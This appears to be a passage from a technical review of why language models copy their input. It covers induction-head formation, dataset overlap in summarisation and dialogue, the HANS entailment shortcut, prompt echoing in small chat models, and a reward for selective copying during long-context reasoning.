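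Researchers disagree about how to interpret that measure. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, treat a similar measure as a sign of learning from context in general, and found that it improved when they strengthened induction heads and worsened when they weakened them. Şahin and colleagues recomputed the original measure using only positions that copying cannot predict, and the ordinary and Hapax models then did about equally well. The original measure therefore seems to reflect mostly copying, which makes it less likely that reducing verbatim copying would damage everything a model learns from its prompt.

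Hapax had one advantage in free writing. The researchers had the 1-billion-parameter models continue short pieces of text, and GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, rated 84% of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent. In the published samples, the ordinary model soon began to repeat itself, while the Hapax model continued the story.

The main comparison uses one training run per method. Two more pairs of runs, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, showed the same pattern. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters did too, scoring 30.3% for Hapax and 18.4% for ordinary training with the answer kept out. The control with randomly dropped tokens ran only to step 5,000. All of these models are small by current standards, and none had instruction tuning, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot trained this way would stop repeating its users' questions,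 or what it would say instead.

### Which repetition makes induction heads form

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) examines how repetitive text has to be before training produces the circuit. It separates two properties of repetition. Frequency is how often a token reappears, and reliability is how often a reappearing token is followed by the same token as before. Both are high in a text where "North" keeps reappearing and "Sea" nearly always follows it. When "the" keeps reappearing with a different noun each time, frequency is still high but reliability is low.

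They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, set the two properties to chosen values, and trained 60 small models with two layers each. Induction heads formed only when the combination was high enough. The researchers fitted this boundary, where P_A is frequency and P_B is reliability:

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the repeated pair has to hold about 37% of the time at a frequency of 10%, and about 89% of the time at a frequency of 1%. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with the values swapped, although the text contained exactly as many repeated pairs. This agrees with the loss argument that a copying rule lowers the loss only if the word it copies is usually right.

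In experiments with natural web text, more repetition led to stronger induction heads but not to earlier ones. None formed when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair, or when the model saw no more than 16 tokens at a time. The timing depended instead on the batch size B (the number of passages per training step) and the context size C (the number of tokens per passage):

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

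N is the number of training tokens after which induction heads begin to form. The formula closely fits 35 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no difference. For Pythia, a family of research models with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula predicts about 0.8 billion tokens out of roughly 300 billion. A model trained on ordinary text therefore learns to copy very early in training.

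Chen and colleagues estimated how much each training text had contributed to an induction head, using a standard approximation of how the head would change if that text counted for slightly more in training. The most influential texts were highly repetitive: XML and LaTeX files, program code, database records, and junk strings such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. The researchers then retrained four models with between 14 and 160 million parameters on altered data. Removing up to 10% of the texts, chosen for their influence, delayed the induction heads or temporarily weakened them, and duplicating such texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect.

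But the altered models eventually scored about the same as the originals. In one test, the heads grew stronger even though the researchers ignored 95% of the texts during the critical period. Removing junk from a pre-training corpus would probably only delay a model's ability to copy, because ordinary prose rewards copying too.

### Useful repetition and spurious overlap

Most of the repetition in these experiments is useful rather than spurious. Fittschen and colleagues measured how much the ability to copy it helps a model early in training. They built an induction circuit by hand and placed it in a model with 127 million parameters, leaving the other parameters random. After training on 30 million words, this model had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model whose parameters all started random. The model with the hand-built circuit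 did as well as one that had already trained on 100 million words of English before the researchers reset its vocabulary. The pre-trained model's lead over the randomly initialised one shrank once the latter had formed an induction circuit from ordinary text.

Making copying easier can also improve a model's other abilities. Godey and Artzi added a component that points directly at earlier tokens and found that their models also predicted tokens better when not copying. After fine-tuning, the full-attention version of their 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 33.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 28.9% for a standard model.

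In the translation experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model learned to copy while restoring damaged sentences, where copying was correct, and this habit caused errors when the task changed to translation. Training on 4.5 million translations removed most, but not all, of the habit. Chatbots go through a similar change of task, from continuing documents to answering questions. To find out whether they also keep some of the copying habit, researchers would have to vary the repetition in pre-training, give every model the same instruction tuning, and count the answers that wrongly repeat the prompt.

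## Observations of ordinary datasets and the models trained on them

Training data can contain a lot of overlap between inputs and outputs without anyone deliberately adding copies, because the people who write the examples usually have the input in front of them and reuse its words. If this overlap teaches copying, models trained on high-overlap datasets should copy more than those trained on low-overlap ones.

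Studies of summarisation, dialogue and long answers fit this prediction. These tasks are more like what chatbots do than translation is, because the input and output are in the same language. But most of the researchers used existing datasets unaltered, and datasets that differ in how much the output overlaps with the input also differ in other ways that could affect copying.

### How datasets acquire overlap

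SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains more than 100,000 questions about short paragraphs. Paid workers read each paragraph, wrote questions about it and marked the answers in the text, so every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The questions also tend to reuse the paragraph's wording.

Long answers overlap with their questions because people often restate a question before answering it. News publishers often take an article's summary from its opening sentences. If those sentences are still in the article, the summary is an exact copy of part of the input. XSum also uses the first sentence of each article as the summary, but removes it from the input, so there is much less overlap.

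In correction and simplification pairs, the output overlaps with the input because most of the text needs no change. For example, if "The tides in North Sea is caused by the moon" is corrected to "The tides in the North Sea are caused by the moon," 10 of the 11 output words occur in the input. When a sentence contains no mistakes, the right output is an exact copy.

The table shows how much people reused the input in four datasets. The dialogue and ELI5 figures come from *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019), and the news figure comes from *To Point or Not to Point* (Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021).

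| Dataset | What people wrote | Measure | Also in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Conversation based on encyclopedia text | All n-grams | 16.0% |
| ConvAI2 | Small talk in an assigned persona | All n-grams | 2.2% |
| ELI5 | Long answers to forum questions | All n-grams | 0.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail | News summaries of several sentences | 5-grams that end a sentence | 12% |

The first three figures use the same formula, so they can be compared. The news figure covers only the ends of sentences, where a summary is most likely to depart from the article, so the overlap across whole summaries is probably higher.

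### A question generator trained on SQuAD

Lopez and colleagues reversed SQuAD's original task by fine-tuning the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to read a paragraph and write a question about it. The model's questions shared a subsequence averaging 6.25 tokens with the paragraph, and some seemed to be phrases from the paragraph turned into questions.

Who, what, when and where questions made up 91.67% of the generated questions and 88.26% of those in the training set. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model learned to copy by default because it trained on many such questions, for which copying a phrase from the paragraph works well. They infer this from the two percentages and do not test it. All six of their models trained on the same questions in different formats, so the results do not show how a different mix of questions would affect copying.

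The figures also support the explanation only weakly. A "who" question need not copy anything, and the researchers do not report how much the human questions in SQuAD overlap with their paragraphs, so the model may have copied no more than people did. Even the small rise in who/what/when/where questions could have come from the researchers' sampling temperature of 0.6. If a model chose the type of question in one step, with a probability of 88% for this type, that temperature would raise the share to about 97%.

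Copying sometimes went wrong. Given a paragraph about how the Los Angeles Times defined Southern California, the model began a reasonable question about which newspaper had done so, but then copied the newspaper's list of seven counties until it reached the 32-token limit partway through "Santa Barbara". In another case it repeated a word from the paragraph in a loop, producing "What is a profession of the profession of the profession" and so on. Such failures were rare, with only 19 of 2,067 outputs not ending in a question mark.

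### Summarisers that choose between copying and generating

In most models, researchers have to infer copying from the output. A pointer-generator, an older kind of recurrent network, makes it easier to observe because it has a separate component for copying. For each word w, it combines two sets of probabilities:

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · P_copy(w)

P_vocab covers the model's vocabulary, and P_copy covers only the words in the article. The model computes a new p_gen, between 0 and 1, for each word it generates. If p_gen is 0.2 and "moon" has a probability of 0.1 from the vocabulary and 0.5 from the article, its total probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42, of which 0.40 comes from copying.

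Wilber and colleagues compared a pointer-generator trained on CNN/DailyMail with one trained on XSum. The average p_gen was 0.204 for the first and 0.828 for the second. Neither model was pre-trained, so neither could have learned copying from other data. The comparison is therefore some of the best observational evidence that the summaries a model trains on affect how much it copies.

The CNN/DailyMail model was most likely to copy numbers and names, and most likely to generate punctuation. At the end of a sentence, p_gen averaged 0.915. This mainly let the model cut a copied sentence short. For example, it reduced a long sentence about a footballer's contract talks to the opening statement that he was not ready to sign. Often the model did not shorten the sentence at all. In its summaries, 52% of the 5-grams that ended a sentence also occurred in the article, compared with 12% in the human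 summaries. A high p_gen therefore does not mean that the words are new, because the vocabulary component can produce the same word that copying would have.

The XSum model copied mostly names and parts of quotations. In both the XSum and CNN/DailyMail models, p_gen tended to fall when the vocabulary component was uncertain. Part of speech explained 23% of the variation in p_gen in the XSum model, compared with 59% in the CNN/DailyMail model.

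The XSum model copied less, but its summaries were not better written. One of them repeated a phrase about a rollercoaster and stated that firefighters were still searching for a man, although the article described a completed rescue. Wilber and colleagues also made the CNN/DailyMail model copy less by setting a minimum for p_gen. With a minimum of 0.75, the model replaced a few words with synonyms but also changed a player's six goals to three. With a minimum of 1, which turned copying off, it invented a match between two other clubs. They examined only a few articles this way, so the experiment does not show how often such errors occur.

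The two training runs differed in more than overlap. XSum summaries are shorter, and the CNN/DailyMail model had an extra mechanism to discourage repetition, which the researchers left out of the XSum model. These differences seem unlikely to explain a fourfold gap in p_gen, but they may have contributed to it.

### Dialogue and long answers

Li and colleagues pre-trained a transformer on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit, then fine-tuned it separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, ConvAI2 and ELI5. With greedy decoding, the fine-tuned models copied from the context far more than people did on all three datasets.

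The researchers then tried to reduce copying with a method called unlikelihood training. The model writes its own reply, and the researchers mark every token in it that belongs to an n-gram already present in the context. Training then lowers the probability of the marked tokens:

L_UL = −Σ log(1 − P(y_t | y_<t, x)), summed over the marked tokens

The penalty is 2.3 when the model gives a copied token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. The researchers multiplied this penalty by a constant, α, and added it to the ordinary loss, which still rewards the model for predicting the human reply.

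| Dataset | People | Ordinary training | With penalty on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 16.0% | 44.1% | 22.9% |
| ConvAI2 | 2.2% | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| ELI5 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

After ordinary training, the models copied between 2.8 and 5.1 times as much as people. Models trained on datasets with more overlap copied more, as the theory predicts. But overlap in the data cannot fully explain the copying, because the models' outputs overlapped with their inputs much more than the training data did. Greedy decoding, which can amplify copying, probably contributed. The CNN/DailyMail summariser, which used beam search, also exceeded the overlap in its training data.

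The penalty brought copying close to the human level on two of the three datasets. But on Wizard of Wikipedia, the share of repeated n-grams within a reply rose from 1.4% to 3.7%, so the model replaced some of its copying from the context with copying from itself. Word overlap with the human replies also fell slightly, from a score of 0.368 to 0.346. The penalty applies to correct and incorrect copies alike, so some of the copying it removed may have been useful. Unlikelihood training punishes copies that the model produces, whereas Hapax removes credit for repetition in human text.

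On ELI5, repetition within answers was a more serious problem than copying from the question. In the ordinary model's answers, 61.7% of n-grams repeated earlier parts of the same answer, compared with 1.0% in human answers. Penalizing only this repetition during training reduced it to 5.5% and also reduced copying from the context from 3.3% to 1.5%. People preferred the resulting answers to the ordinary model's, but because the training targeted repetition, this does not show that they would notice or value a reduction in input copying.

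### Instruction-tuning data

Overlap in instruction-tuning data matters most for current chatbots, but few published studies measure it. Okulska and colleagues searched such data for echoed prompts, a narrower question best discussed alongside their tests of current models. Most other evidence concerns what models write after instruction tuning rather than the data used to tune them.

The most detailed comparison is *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026). It uses 707 English conversations in which a model replaced one of the two speakers, so each model reply could be compared with what a person had written at the same point. It covers eight Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning.

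All 16 model versions used words more similar to the previous speaker's than the human replies did, on a measure that gave less weight to common words. Instruction tuning raised this similarity in four models and lowered it in four. If instruction-tuning data generally taught models to reuse the user's words, the similarity should have risen in most of them. The result is weak evidence against that idea, because the conversations were small talk, replies could not exceed 40 tokens, and similar words may only mean that a reply stayed on the subject.

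The result for grammar was different and depended on whether the comparison controlled for the amount of grammatical structure in the replies. Instruction tuning increased the reuse of the previous speaker's grammatical patterns by 2 to 9 percentage points in all eight models, but the tuned models' replies also contained more structure, which gave them more chances to match any sentence. When Eberstadt compared replies with equal amounts of structure, the odds of reusing a given pattern were about 40% lower after instruction tuning. Raw overlap would be misleading in a study of instruction data for the same reason, since a long response will share more with its instruction than a short one even if the writer copied nothing.

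### Task, decoding and model size

The XSum summariser copied much less than the CNN/DailyMail one, which supports the theory that overlap between summaries and their source articles in the training data leads to copying. If the two had copied equally, it would have been hard to argue that this overlap matters. But the correlation does not show how much of the copying comes from overlap, or whether the copied words were mistakes.

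The type of task is the most important confound. Speakers in Wizard of Wikipedia have encyclopedia text to draw on, and a good reply should use it, so the human replies and the model's both contain a lot of copying. A model that copies only when the task calls for it would show the same pattern here as one that copies regardless of the task. To tell the two apart, researchers could train models on the same inputs with two sets of good outputs, one that reuses the input's wording and one that avoids it.

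The decoding method is a second confound. When Li and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with beam search on Wizard of Wikipedia, the share of copied n-grams rose from 44.1% to 58.2% with the same model and training data. The question generator sampled its outputs, the dialogue models used greedy decoding and the summarisers used beam search, so comparing their copying rates would partly measure the difference in decoding.

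The models also differ in size and pre-training. Eberstadt found no steady trend with size, and the instruction-tuned model whose grammatical reuse most exceeded people's was one of the smallest, with 1 billion parameters. The translation experiments with mBART showed that a pre-trained model can copy before it is trained on the dataset being studied. This affects the question generator and the dialogue models but not the pointer-generators.

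### Shared words as a sign of entailment

Classification is a clearer test of whether models learn a shortcut from shared words, because the right answer does not depend on how much a writer chose to borrow from the input. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The model produces only a label, so it cannot copy its input, but it can treat shared words as evidence for the label "entailment".

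*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. The premise contained every word of the hypothesis and entailed it in 2,158 pairs, but contained every word without entailing it in only 261. A model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negation in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis, so a model could handle those with a second shortcut about the word "not".

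The researchers suspect that this imbalance comes from how people write such data, and would appear in any dataset made in the same way. They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but only half of the hypotheses follow. It covers three versions of the shortcut:

- **Lexical overlap:** the words match in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."
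- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced."
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept."

On HANS, four models trained on MNLI nearly always answered "entailment". They were right on almost all pairs where that was the correct answer, but their accuracy was below 10% on most kinds of pair where it was not. BERT, then one of the best models, got every pair wrong when the only change was that the subject and object had been swapped. Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, with an accuracy of 76%, but they did equally well whether or not the correct answer was "entailment", so the difficulty of the pairs for humans does not explain the models' one-sided errors.

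To test whether the data were responsible, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of MNLI, and retrained the models. Most then did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and so could not solve some of the pairs. BERT's score on the ordinary MNLI test hardly changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that test could not have revealed the shortcut. The result comes from an intervention, not just a correlation, and supports the prediction that examples in which a shortcut fails will weaken that shortcut.

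Adding data did not fully fix the problem. In a further experiment, the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT learned to handle some of these types, but it got 0% on passive sentences that did entail their hypotheses. The added data still contained many passives that did not, and BERT had probably learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis. Training examples that penalise copying could likewise teach a model a new shortcut if they all share some other feature.

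Generative models can also favor a line that shares words with an earlier one but contradicts it. Li and colleagues gave their dialogue model a description of a speaker who likes watching sports but does not like running. The model assigned a slightly higher probability to "I love running" as the next line than to "I despise running". In a larger test, it preferred a neutral line to a contradictory one only 18% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the many words that contradictions share with the earlier line. After unlikelihood training on examples of contradictions, the model preferred the neutral line 78% of the time.

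### Later models on HANS

Newer models still learn the shortcut when fine-tuned on MNLI, though less strongly. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both models scored at least 92% on MNLI and about 99% on the HANS pairs with entailment, but less than 50% on the pairs without it. For comparison, *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding and correcting shortcuts, reports a result for BERT on the lexical-overlap pairs.

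*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that models given the task in a prompt vary much more. The table gives their accuracy on HANS pairs without entailment, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Model | How it received the task | HANS pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Fine-tuning on MNLI | Lexical overlap | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on part of MNLI | All three types | 39.2% |
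| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning on part of MNLI | All three types | 45.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Prompt without examples | Lexical overlap | 40.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Prompt with three MNLI examples | Lexical overlap | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Prompt asking for reasoning steps | Lexical overlap | 69.7% |
| GPT-4 | Prompt without examples | Lexical overlap | 100% |
| GPT-4 | Prompt without examples | Subsequence | 73.5% |

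Three ordinary examples made Llama 2 Chat 70B answer "entailment" almost every time. The smaller versions did better with examples, at 75.3% for 7 billion parameters and 48.5% for 13 billion, so a larger model does not always do better. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite for base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, whose accuracy improved with both examples and size. However, its accuracy figures cover all of HANS and do not separate the pairs where the shortcut fails.

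A model can score low on HANS pairs without entailment because it relies on shared words or because it answers "entailment" to everything. ChatGLM3-6B seems to do the latter. With examples in the prompt, it scored 0% on these pairs, but it also scored only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where guessing among three labels gives 33%. Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 57.8% on the MNLI pairs, so it was not giving the same answer every time, and word overlap is a more plausible explanation for its errors on HANS.

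None of these tests includes the strongest current models. The closest recent evidence is from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which removed all nouns from MNLI sentences to see how well models could still answer. RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned on MNLI, kept 72% of its above-chance performance. Prompted models kept less, with GPT-4o at 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 49% and Mistral Large 3 at 36%. They may therefore depend less on superficial cues, although the remaining verbs and negations can also give legitimate evidence for an answer.

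## Current models that repeat the prompt

Two studies from 2026 measured copying in recent language models. Okulska and colleagues examined small chat models that reply to a message by repeating it, and Fang and colleagues examined reasoning models that fill their reasoning with passages from a long prompt. Neither group varied the overlap in the models' original training data, so their results show more about how copying happens and its effects than about where it comes from.

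### Prompts chosen to cause echoes

Okulska and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and SmolLM families. They first built two sets of 384 prompts that were likely to produce echoes.

For set A, each model wrote short texts such as explanations, code snippets and configuration files. The researchers sent each text back to the model that had written it, as if a user had typed it, and sampled ten replies. They kept the text if at least one reply repeated a long enough run of it.

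For set B, each model answered a short request and then received its own answer as a new message, without the earlier exchange in its context. After ten rounds, the latest answer became a prompt. The researchers did not screen these prompts, but the procedure favours text that the model repeats. When a model repeats a message, it receives the same message in the next round, so the chain can keep producing that message.

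Many of these prompts don't ask for anything. Those in set B often read like an assistant's reply, which the model has to treat as a message from a user. Asking what the user wants would be more helpful than echoing the message. A model that echoes such a message might still respond normally to a question such as "What causes the tides in the North Sea?" The researchers warn that their rates, measured on these selected prompts, do not estimate how often models echo in everyday use.

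### Echo rates by model and temperature

The table shows the share of replies that began with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens. For each prompt, the researchers generated 20 replies at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

| Model | Set A, temperature 1 | Set A, greedy | Set B, temperature 1 | Set B, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.08% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.52% |
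| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.13% | 3.65% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.03% | 2.34% | 8.95% | 9.11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.94% | 0.26% | 0.27% | 1.56% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.38% | 1.04% | 0.29% | 1.56% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.63% | 5.73% | 2.27% | 12.50% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, quantised | 4.87% | 10.16% | 5.51% | 15.36% |

Even on prompts chosen to cause echoes, many of the rates are below 1%. The highest rate, 15.36%, is 59 of 384 prompts. The lowest greedy rate above zero, 0.26%, is a single prompt, so small differences between models mean little.

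Quantised models store their parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Averaged over both sets at a temperature of 1, SmolLM2's echo rate rose from 1.95% to 5.19% with quantisation, while OLMo-2 1B's fell from 0.61% to 0.38%. The quantised models also ran in different software, which may have contributed to these changes.

Greedy decoding produced more echoes than sampling at a temperature of 1 in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt set, counting the quantised versions. For some prompts, then, copying is the most probable choice from the first token on, so unlucky sampling can't account for all echoes. SmolLM2 echoed 2.27% of the time on set B when sampling and 12.50% with greedy decoding. The theory predicts this kind of amplification when a copy is the most likely reply to a prompt but has only a modest probability.

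Gemma's echo rate on set B, by contrast, was about 9% with both greedy decoding and sampling at a temperature of 1, which would make sense if the same few prompts produced an echo nearly every time. Most of the greedy echoes were complete, but all of those sampled at a temperature of 1 stopped before the end of the prompt.

Most of the prompts that SmolLM2 echoed at low temperatures came from other models, so a tendency to echo text that resembles its own writing does not explain its behaviour.

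### A search of the instruction data

OLMo-2 and SmolLM2 have public instruction-tuning data, so Okulska and colleagues could check whether the echoed prompts resembled text the models had trained on. They recorded a match if a prompt's first five words occurred together anywhere in a training document. For comparison, they used 128 prompts that had not produced an echo during screening.

| Model family | Echoed prompts with a match | Comparison prompts with a match |
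|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 32.63% | 9.38% |
| SmolLM2 | 26.33% | 17.97% |

Echoed prompts matched more often in both families, but most had no match. The researchers conclude that memorisation influences echoing somewhat but does not explain it well.

Even that influence is uncertain, because a five-word match is a very weak criterion. Many unrelated texts could begin with "Here is an example of". The two groups of prompts also differ. Some echoed prompts came from set B and read like assistant replies, which are very common in instruction-tuning data. Such prompts could match more often because of their style, whether or not the model had memorised anything.

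The search looks for a prompt's opening anywhere in a document, so it also does not test whether the models learned to echo from training examples whose response repeats the instruction. Testing this overlap explanation would require counting those examples, removing them, and retraining the model.

### Forced openings and disabled heads

The researchers then forced each reply to the 128 comparison prompts to begin with the first two, three or five tokens of the prompt, and let the model continue by sampling. The table shows how many replies became echoes.

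| Model | Two tokens forced | Three tokens forced | Five tokens forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.7% | 24.3% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4% | 10.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 16.1% | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 1.7% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 1.8% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11.7% | 20.3% | 26.1% |

The most striking case is Qwen3.5 4B, which almost never echoed on its own, even on prompts selected for echoing, but did so about 40% of the time when its reply was forced to start with five tokens copied from the prompt. This resembles the lock-in that Ott and colleagues measured in translation, though the effect is weaker, since most replies here stopped copying even after five forced tokens. The theory predicts slower lock-in when the input and output share a language.

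To find out what keeps the copying going, the researchers ranked each model's attention heads by their prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens. They then set the output of the 16 highest-scoring heads to zero and repeated the first experiment at a temperature of 1. As a control, they did the same with 16 randomly chosen heads. The table gives the number of echoes among 15,360 replies from each model.

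| Model | All heads working | 16 copying heads off | 16 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96 | 2 | 43 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 764 | 0 | 715 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 109 | 0 | 86 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 53 | 2 | 54 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 302 | 6 | 226 |

Switching off the copying heads reduced the total number of echoes across the six models from 1,334 to 10, while switching off the random heads reduced it to 1,129. Switching off only eight copying heads left 27 echoes. Switching off the random heads had a larger effect in Llama and Qwen, reducing echoes by about half, but Qwen had only ten to begin with.

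This is strong evidence that verbatim echoes depend on these heads. But the researchers counted only echoes, so the result doesn't show that the models gave better replies without them. A model that can no longer repeat names and numbers might fail in other ways. Some echoes may also have turned into paraphrases, which a count of matching tokens would miss. Feucht and colleagues saw this happen when they disabled token-level copying heads.

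The experiment does not show what causes a model to start echoing its prompt. Transformers normally develop copying heads when trained on ordinary text, so the presence of these heads cannot explain why SmolLM2 echoes far more often than Qwen. Instruction tuning is a plausible cause of the difference because it influences how a model begins its replies, but testing this would require changing the training data rather than the heads.

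### Copying during long-context reasoning

Fang and colleagues studied copying in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Some of this copying is useful, because a model may need to collect facts from different parts of a long document. The problem they describe is repetitive copying, in which a model copies passage after passage without making progress.

Seven reasoning models were tested on GSM-Infinite, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem takes 10 to 20 steps to solve, and the numbers it needs are scattered among irrelevant numerical descriptions. The test used versions with 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

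The share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occurred in the prompt rose with length in every model. At 8,000 tokens, it ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, it was 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus, which had started at 41.5%.

Part of this increase could be accidental, but ten-token matches rarely are. For Qwen3.5-9B at 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of ten-token sequences in the output also occurred in the prompt, so the model was clearly copying long passages.

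The researchers then compared copying with accuracy, using ten-token overlap at the longest length. The table combines their results for DeepSeek-V3.2 across problems of different difficulty.

| Ten-token overlap | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 208 | 55% |
| 20% to 40% | 721 | 64% |
| 40% to 60% | 105 | 11% |
| 60% or more | 16 | 0% |

Accuracy collapses once overlap passes 40%. Average reasoning length rises from about 21,000 tokens at low overlap to more than 58,000 at the highest.

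Hard problems might cause both copying and mistakes, so the researchers also grouped the attempts by the number of steps the problem required. Every group showed the same sharp drop in accuracy, but each group except the easiest had only 9 to 14 attempts with overlap above 40%.

However, only about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's wrong answers involved heavy copying, because nearly 90% of its attempts had less than 40% overlap. The model also did better with 20% to 40% overlap than with less, and this held in six of the seven difficulty groups. Moderate copying may help, or it may just be a sign that the model has found the facts it needs.

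It is also unclear whether copying causes failure or results from it. Copying takes up tokens that a model could use to solve the problem, and most of the high-overlap attempts by two smaller Qwen models ran out of tokens before finishing. But a model may also copy the prompt because it has lost track of the problem and is stuck, in which case copying would be a symptom of failure as well as a cause.

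Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. Ten-token overlap was below 20% in 94% of its attempts. Its accuracy still fell at higher overlap, but its reasoning did not get longer.

### What the models copied

Fang and colleagues used the grounding ratio to measure whether a model chose useful passages to copy, which the amount of copying alone cannot show. The ratio divides the reasoning's overlap with the relevant text by its overlap with the irrelevant text. For example, if 30% of the ten-token sequences in the reasoning occur in the relevant text and 10% occur in the irrelevant text, the ratio is 3.

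When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly, its reasoning overlapped more with the relevant text and less with the irrelevant text than when it answered incorrectly, so its ratio of relevant to irrelevant overlap was higher. Five of the six other models also had higher median ratios when they were right. Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception, probably because it copied so little that the ratio was less informative.

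Fang and colleagues conclude that the root cause of harmful copying is a failure to focus on the relevant evidence. The comparison fits that explanation but does not prove it. A model that understands a problem will naturally quote the facts it uses, so a high ratio could result from successful reasoning.

### A reward for selective copying

To test the explanation, the researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models with reinforcement learning. Their reward, called GEAR, adds two terms for copying to the usual reward for a correct answer:

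R = R_acc + 0.1 × Overlap₃(y‖x_key) − 0.3 × Overlap₃(y‖x_distractor)

R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, y is the model's reasoning, and x_key and x_distractor are the relevant and irrelevant parts of the prompt. The penalty leaves out three-token sequences that occur in both parts.

If 10% of the three-token sequences in a piece of reasoning occur in the relevant text and 60% occur only in the irrelevant text, the copying terms add 0.01 to the reward and subtract 0.18. They can never add more than 0.1 or subtract more than 0.3, so a correct answer always receives a higher reward than an incorrect one. The copying terms matter most when a model's eight attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, because the training method compares attempts at the same problem and the accuracy reward is then the same for all eight.

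The reward requires training problems with labelled evidence. The researchers used two kinds of computer-generated problem and 1,200 questions about ordinary documents. They picked one to three short passages from each document and had a language model write a question using only those passages. They kept the question if a model could answer it correctly from the passages alone.

The table gives average scores for Qwen3.5-9B on separate long-context benchmarks. The version with the penalty alone appears only in the shorter tests.

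| Training reward | Up to 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.7 | 59.2 |
| Correct answers only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Correct answers, plus bonus for relevant overlap | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| Correct answers, minus penalty for irrelevant overlap | 72.0 | not reported |
| Correct answers, with both copying terms | 81.3 | 74.8 |

At 128,000 tokens, the full reward beat the accuracy-only reward by 4.6 points for one model and by 2.1 and 2.8 points for the other two. All the training prompts were 16,000 to 32,000 tokens long.

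The copying bonus and the copying penalty were each harmful on their own. With the bonus, a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, copied slightly more on the Ruler benchmark than with the accuracy-only reward, and its reasoning doubled in length from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. The researchers suggest that the penalty alone fails because it also discourages useful copying. Other attempts to improve answers by reducing overlap in general could fail for the same reason.

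With both reward terms, three-token overlap in the larger model fell from 35.7% to 27.0% on Ruler, and from 27.2% to 22.6% on LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long documents. Changing the training reward therefore changed how much the model copied, which is causal evidence that the correlations could not provide. It is less clear that reduced copying caused the gain in accuracy, because the full reward also provides information about which passages matter, which could improve the model's answers in other ways.

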